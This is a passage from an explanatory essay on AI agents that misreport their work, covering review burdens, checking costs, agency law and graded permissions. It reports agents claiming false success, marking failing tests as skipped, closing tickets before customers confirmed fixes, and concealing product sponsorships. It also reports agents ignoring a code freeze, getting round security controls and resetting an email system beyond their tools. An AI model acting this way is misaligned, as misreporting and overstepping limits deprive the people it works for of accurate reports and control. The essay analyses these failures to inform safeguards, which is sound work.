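After a user catches a misreport, sorting it out takes an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time, as noted earlier. Of the 286 cases that Yang and colleagues traced, half took under six minutes, but a tenth took more than half an hour. In these cases, 40% of users' messages expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in other sessions.

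The 12.71 minutes include only the time the agent spent responding and running tools, not the time users spent reading and thinking. They also leave out the effort of finding the problem, because the clock starts after the misreport. But part of the time went on finishing the work. With the unchanged pull request, the agent would have had to push its work to the right place even if it had reported honestly. An honest report would have saved the user from discovering the problem and arguing about it.

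A larger difficulty is that agents produce work faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests with AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them. The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

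The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. Because the total had grown so much, roughly nine times as many pull requests went through without any human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment.

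The company saw no obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix after merging AI-written work than to open a new feature. This is the best evidence here that people can check less without disaster. But somebody has to notice a fault before undoing it, so these measures miss the hidden failures that worry critics. He and colleagues say their measures also miss incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so other companies may see smaller increases in output and less pressure on reviewers.

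### Which work is cheap to check

Companies that deploy agents usually combine several of these checks, as Microsoft noted after its researchers published *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. In their experiment, models transformed documents and then reversed each change, so any remaining difference from the original was damage. The strongest models degraded the content by roughly 19% to 34% over 20 delegated steps. Some readers took this as a case against delegation. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* replies that the test used a simple agent with little human checking, and that deployed systems can reduce the damage with verification loops, specialized tools, and software that coordinates the steps.

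Microsoft is right that the experiment doesn't describe every product. But its post doesn't measure how much these safeguards help, and the company sells AI systems. Models degraded Python code by less than 1% on average, which supports the idea that some work suits delegation much better than other work. Code may hold up better because developers can test it automatically, in training and in use, though the models' long exposure to code could also explain the result.

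The cost of checking varies widely with the kind of work.

| Work | Cheapest good check | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing a refund or updating a pull request | Look at the database or the pull request | Seconds | Whether the agent broke a rule on the way |
| Fixing a bug that somebody can reproduce | A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new | Minutes, once the test exists | Conditions the test doesn't cover |
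| Reviewing a large folder of files | Search the log for text from every file | Seconds, with a program | Whether the agent understood what it opened |
| Listing the risky clauses in a set of contracts | A lawyer reads the contracts | About as long as the job itself | Little, if the lawyer is careful |
| Open-ended research | Experts examine the reasoning or repeat the work | Possibly as much as the research | Questions on which experts disagree |

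For the first two kinds of work, checks can largely replace trust in the report, so the objection is much weaker there. For the last two, checks mostly move the work to somebody else. The file review falls in between. The check that Smyth and colleagues used would expose an agent that claimed to have read files it never opened, but an agent can open every file and still miss a defect.

Even in the harder cases, part of the report is easy to check. A lawyer can quickly confirm that each clause on the agent's list exists and is risky, but has to read the contracts to find the risky clauses the agent left out. The firm could estimate how many it missed by hiding some known risky clauses in the contracts, as Smyth's team did with defects. If the agent lists nine of ten hidden clauses, it probably finds most clauses that resemble them, but the lawyer still won't know which real ones are missing.

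## What authority could an agent that sometimes misreports still be given?

As with an AI agent, a law firm that gives its contracts to a junior lawyer can't be sure what it will get back. The junior might skim the last forty pages without saying so and miss a clause. Firms delegate the reading anyway, so unreliable reporting alone doesn't rule out delegation. But some of the ways a firm protects itself against a careless junior don't work on software.

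### People leave out their failures too

In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services estimated that hospitals' incident-reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. That figure isn't equivalent to the one from OverclaimBench, where agents gave misleading reports on 80.4% of their incomplete reviews, although the two look similarly bad. Hospital staff often hadn't recognised an event as something to report, some of the harm was unavoidable, and a nurse who filed no form may still have told the doctor. The agents gave misleading answers to somebody who had asked what the review covered.

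Still, the hospital figure counts against the strictest version of the objection, which is that nobody should have authority until their reports are complete. Hospitals give staff authority even though their reports are incomplete. They also look for failures in other ways, such as auditing patients' charts, and vary what staff may do alone. A nurse can usually take a temperature unsupervised, but many hospitals expect a second nurse to check a high-risk drug before anyone gives it.

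### What backs up a person's word

Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates work to someone who then knows more than the principal about how it went. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the law professor Noam Kolt sorts the usual remedies into incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and argues that all of them fit AI agents poorly.

Liability discourages contractors from lying about finished work, because they can lose money in court. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, point out that liability can't deter an AI agent, which has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. Giving an agent assets could make things worse. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who argues that a program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else.

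Dismissal is only a partial remedy for misreporting. A user can withdraw an agent's permissions at once, which is easier than dismissing an employee, but the replacement will probably run on the same model, and the dismissal won't deter other copies. The agent's developer does have a reputation to protect, and Kolt cites an argument that producers of AI systems may be very sensitive to reputational damage. But failures that customers don't discover do that reputation the least damage.

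It is harder to judge how much personal knowledge helps with agents. A partner learns over several years which juniors admit that they ran out of time. An agent's user can learn something similar, perhaps faster, because every copy of a model shares the same training and one careful test can inform thousands of users. But this knowledge goes out of date when the developer replaces the model, and it helps less if the agent fails on different tasks each time, as in the Princeton researchers' comparison.

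Kolt also argues that incentives target the wrong problem, because human agents often fail through disloyalty, while AI agents often fail through incompetence. This is too simple for misreporting, because training scores work much like incentives, and an agent may report false successes because graders rewarded such reports during training. But the developer sets those scores, and the person who receives the false report cannot change them.

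### The duty to tell the principal

Common law, which judges build up through their decisions, has dealt with unreliable reports for centuries. In law, an agent is a person who acts for a principal, under the principal's control. The standard summary of the American rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. Courts and legislatures widely treat it as authoritative, although it isn't a statute.

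Section 8.11 of the Restatement, which Kolt quotes, requires a legal agent to use "reasonable effort to provide the principal with facts" when the agent knows that the principal would want them or when they are material to the agent's duties. The agent must also disclose its own breaches and bears the burden of showing that it disclosed enough. In *Andrews v Ramsay* (1903), an English judge put the general idea more simply, saying that a principal "is entitled to have an honest agent".

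This duty covers silence as well as false statements. A human programmer who switched off a failing test and didn't mention it would probably have breached it, even if everything in the report was true. The duty also leaves the agent less room to decide for itself what matters. OpenAI's research model treated the test funds it spent as abandoned, but a human contractor who used a stranger's account would have to ask whether the client would want to know.

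The duty is hard to apply to an AI agent because it depends on what the agent "knows" or "should know". Kolt calls it an open scientific question how to find out what an AI agent knows and whether it communicates that accurately. Cheong and colleagues go further and argue that disclosure requires an ability to introspect that AI agents lack.

That argument is strong for some facts and weak for others. An agent might need something like introspection to say how confident it is or why it chose a method, but it can read in its log that two tests failed. A company could therefore define what an agent "should know" as whatever its tool results contain, and treat a report that leaves out a failed test as defective without deciding what the model believed. This definition wouldn't cover results that the surrounding software had dropped.

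The company that supplies an agent may cause some of its omissions. Cheong and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wu and others in which 23 language models recommended products. Most of the models favoured sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. A human broker who did this would breach the duty of loyalty as well as the duty to inform. Training an agent to admit its own failures wouldn't solve this problem if the supplier instructed it to favour a sponsor.

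### Who answers for a false report

A court is unlikely to hold the AI agent itself responsible. According to Dalton Powell, a legal agent must be a person, and the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects courts to look instead at the person or company that deployed the system. According to a summary by another firm, Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay argue that the law can attribute an AI system's conduct to developers, deployers or users without treating the system as a person.

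Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) that human staff commit within the scope of their work. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains why principals in general are held responsible. If they could keep the gains from an agent's dealings but refuse liability for the harm, outsiders would stop dealing with agents.

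In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt because the airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. This was a hallucination about company policy, not a misreport of the chatbot's own actions, but the same reasoning would probably apply if an agent told a customer that it had sent a refund when it hadn't.

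The position is different when the agent misleads the person who deployed it. If it falsely tells the shop's programmer that it has fixed the double charge, the shop still owes its customers their money back. The shop could claim against a human contractor for breach of duty, but with an AI agent it would have to pursue a company that supplied the agent. Cheong and colleagues explain that this is hard because the companies that train the model, host it and build the agent all shape its behaviour, few of them leave evidence of what they contributed, and the user has no contract with most of them.

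*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that courts judge such cases by factors that tort law already uses, including control, authorization, reliance, foreseeability and deviation from the assigned task. These could also count against the shop, since a developer whose documents tell users to supervise the agent could argue that the shop shouldn't have relied on an unchecked report. Cheong and colleagues want new rules that divide liability among the companies involved. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues for updating agency law step by step rather than designing a framework from scratch, because nobody can foresee every complication.

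Until courts or legislatures settle who is liable, whoever gives an agent authority should expect to bear much of the loss from its hidden failures, which is a good reason to choose its permissions carefully.

### Permissions that depend on the action

The objection treats authority as something an agent either has or lacks, but the shop can grant permission for one action and refuse it for another. Three properties of the action matter most: whether somebody can undo it, how cheaply somebody can check it without relying on the report, and how much harm it can do before anyone notices. The shop might set its agent's permissions like this:

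| Action | Can somebody undo it? | Check that doesn't use the report | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a fix in a separate copy of the code | Yes, by discarding the copy | Compare the two copies | Allowed |
| Merge the fix into the shop's main code | Yes, within minutes | The shop's own system runs the tests | Allowed once the tests pass |
| Release new payment code to customers | The code, yes; wrong charges need refunds | Compare charges with orders every night | A person approves it |
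| Delete production data | Only from a backup | None that comes in time | Not allowed |

Drafting needs the least trust. If the agent says it fixed a bug but didn't, the shop loses the time it takes to find out, and no customer sees the draft.

The shop decides whether to merge code based on the test result and ignores the agent's account of it. That protects the shop only if the agent can't change the tests. Mittal and colleagues collected a complaint from a user who asked an agent to make failing tests pass and then found that it had marked them to be skipped. The shop should therefore block any merge that changes the tests or the system that runs them until a person has looked at it. The agent's own status updates shouldn't count either. In a customer-support example from the same collection, a company measured its agent on how fast it resolved tickets, and the agent marked tickets as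 resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed.

The nightly comparison limits the harm from a faulty release. As a rough example, suppose the shop takes 1,000 orders a day, a faulty fix still charges one customer in 100 twice, and staff need 20 minutes to sort out each case. If nobody notices for a month, 300 customers are affected and staff spend 100 hours on the problem. If the nightly comparison catches the fault, about ten customers are affected and staff spend a little over three hours. The earlier thresholds for a five-minute check were about two hours of lost time for agent B and ten and a half for agent C. Without the nightly comparison, the shop should therefore check both agents' work by hand. With it, the shop should still check B's work but could stop checking C's, if this is about as bad as a hidden failure gets.

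Deletion is different because even if the agent immediately and honestly reports that it wiped the customer records, the records are still gone. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning in 1960 about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people can't intervene before it is complete (quoted in the published version of Kolt 2026). For such actions, the error rate matters more than the honesty of the report, so better reporting alone wouldn't justify permission to delete. A tested backup might, since it would let the shop restore the records.

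### Enforcing the limits

The shop must enforce these limits outside the agent. Lemkin's code freeze was an instruction, and the Replit agent ignored it. Replit later separated the databases, which restricted what the agent could reach. In the complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected, users described agents ignoring an explicit instruction 863 times and getting round a security control 88 times. This is some evidence that controls hold better than instructions. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because participants in the same study judged circumvention to be among the failures hardest to notice, and many users have no such controls.

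A missing tool isn't a reliable limit if the agent has another way to act. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its whole email set-up instead, with approval from Natalie, who wasn't the owner. A rule that requires a person's approval should therefore specify whose.

The approver also needs to see something other than the agent's summary. Under a comparable rule in the Restatement, a principal's consent to otherwise disloyal conduct counts only if the agent has disclosed the material facts. After an agent made changes beyond its task, one of Mittal's participants began reviewing the recorded changes before accepting them "rather than trusting the agent's summary".

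Subagents can also undo the limits on an agent's authority. The Restatement allows a legal agent to appoint a subagent only if the agent has authority to do so, and makes the agent responsible to the principal for the subagent's actions. The equivalent rule for the shop is that a subagent never has more permissions than the agent that started it.

### Would the limits last?

Critics can accept that graded permissions would work and still doubt that companies will keep them. Approvals take time, and after a hundred without a problem, the next one looks pointless. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders write in *AI & Humans*, published on Schneier on Security, that leaders of many organisations are urging their teams to adopt agents but struggling to get any benefit from them. A manager in that position may see the approval step as the obstacle. Human review had already become less common at the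 software company that asked its engineers to double their output.

The 73 experienced users in Mittal's study give some indication of how people set limits on agents in 2026. When they described how they would respond to a failure, the most common longer-term remedy was to change the agent's instructions (36% of the remedies). They tended to propose tighter permissions after an agent overstepped its authority and manual checks after it misreported something. Participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest permission changes than those who had experienced one. The latter group preferred instructions and manual checks, which are easier to set up but also easier for the agent or a tired user to ignore. These are the habits of individuals, nearly half of them software engineers, and a bank's rules for its agents may be much stricter.

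People who had experienced a failure also rated it as less serious and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned that the problem was manageable, or grown used to it, as Willison fears he has. The sample can't show which, because it consisted of people who still use agents often, and anyone who gave up after a bad failure was unlikely to be in it.

Pressure can also push deployers to tighten limits. Replit restricted its agent's access within days of a public embarrassment, and a deployer who expects to pay for false reports has a reason to keep limits in place. Public standards may help too. According to Shapira and colleagues, NIST announced an initiative in February 2026 that prioritizes standards for agent identity, authorization and security. But these pressures are weakest for hidden failures that nobody traces to a loosened limit.

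Defenders of delegation reply that waiting also has drawbacks. Kolt writes that productivity gains and risks both grow with the scope of what people delegate. Someone who refused to use agent C until its reports were perfect would avoid 8 hidden failures in 1,000 tasks but give up 990 completed ones. But the gains aren't guaranteed. Schneier and Sanders cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel 40% of agent projects within two years, largely because they have used agents for work where agents can't make a meaningful difference.

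The shop can avoid much of that cost by letting the agent draft and merge but not delete. The agent still does the slow part, and a person spends a few minutes on each release. Schneier and Sanders recommend a similar division in customer service, with agents collecting information and suggesting common solutions while people handle unusual cases, especially those with legal or financial consequences. The lawyer with a stack of contracts gains much less from this, because limiting the agent's permissions doesn't reveal which risky clauses it left out.
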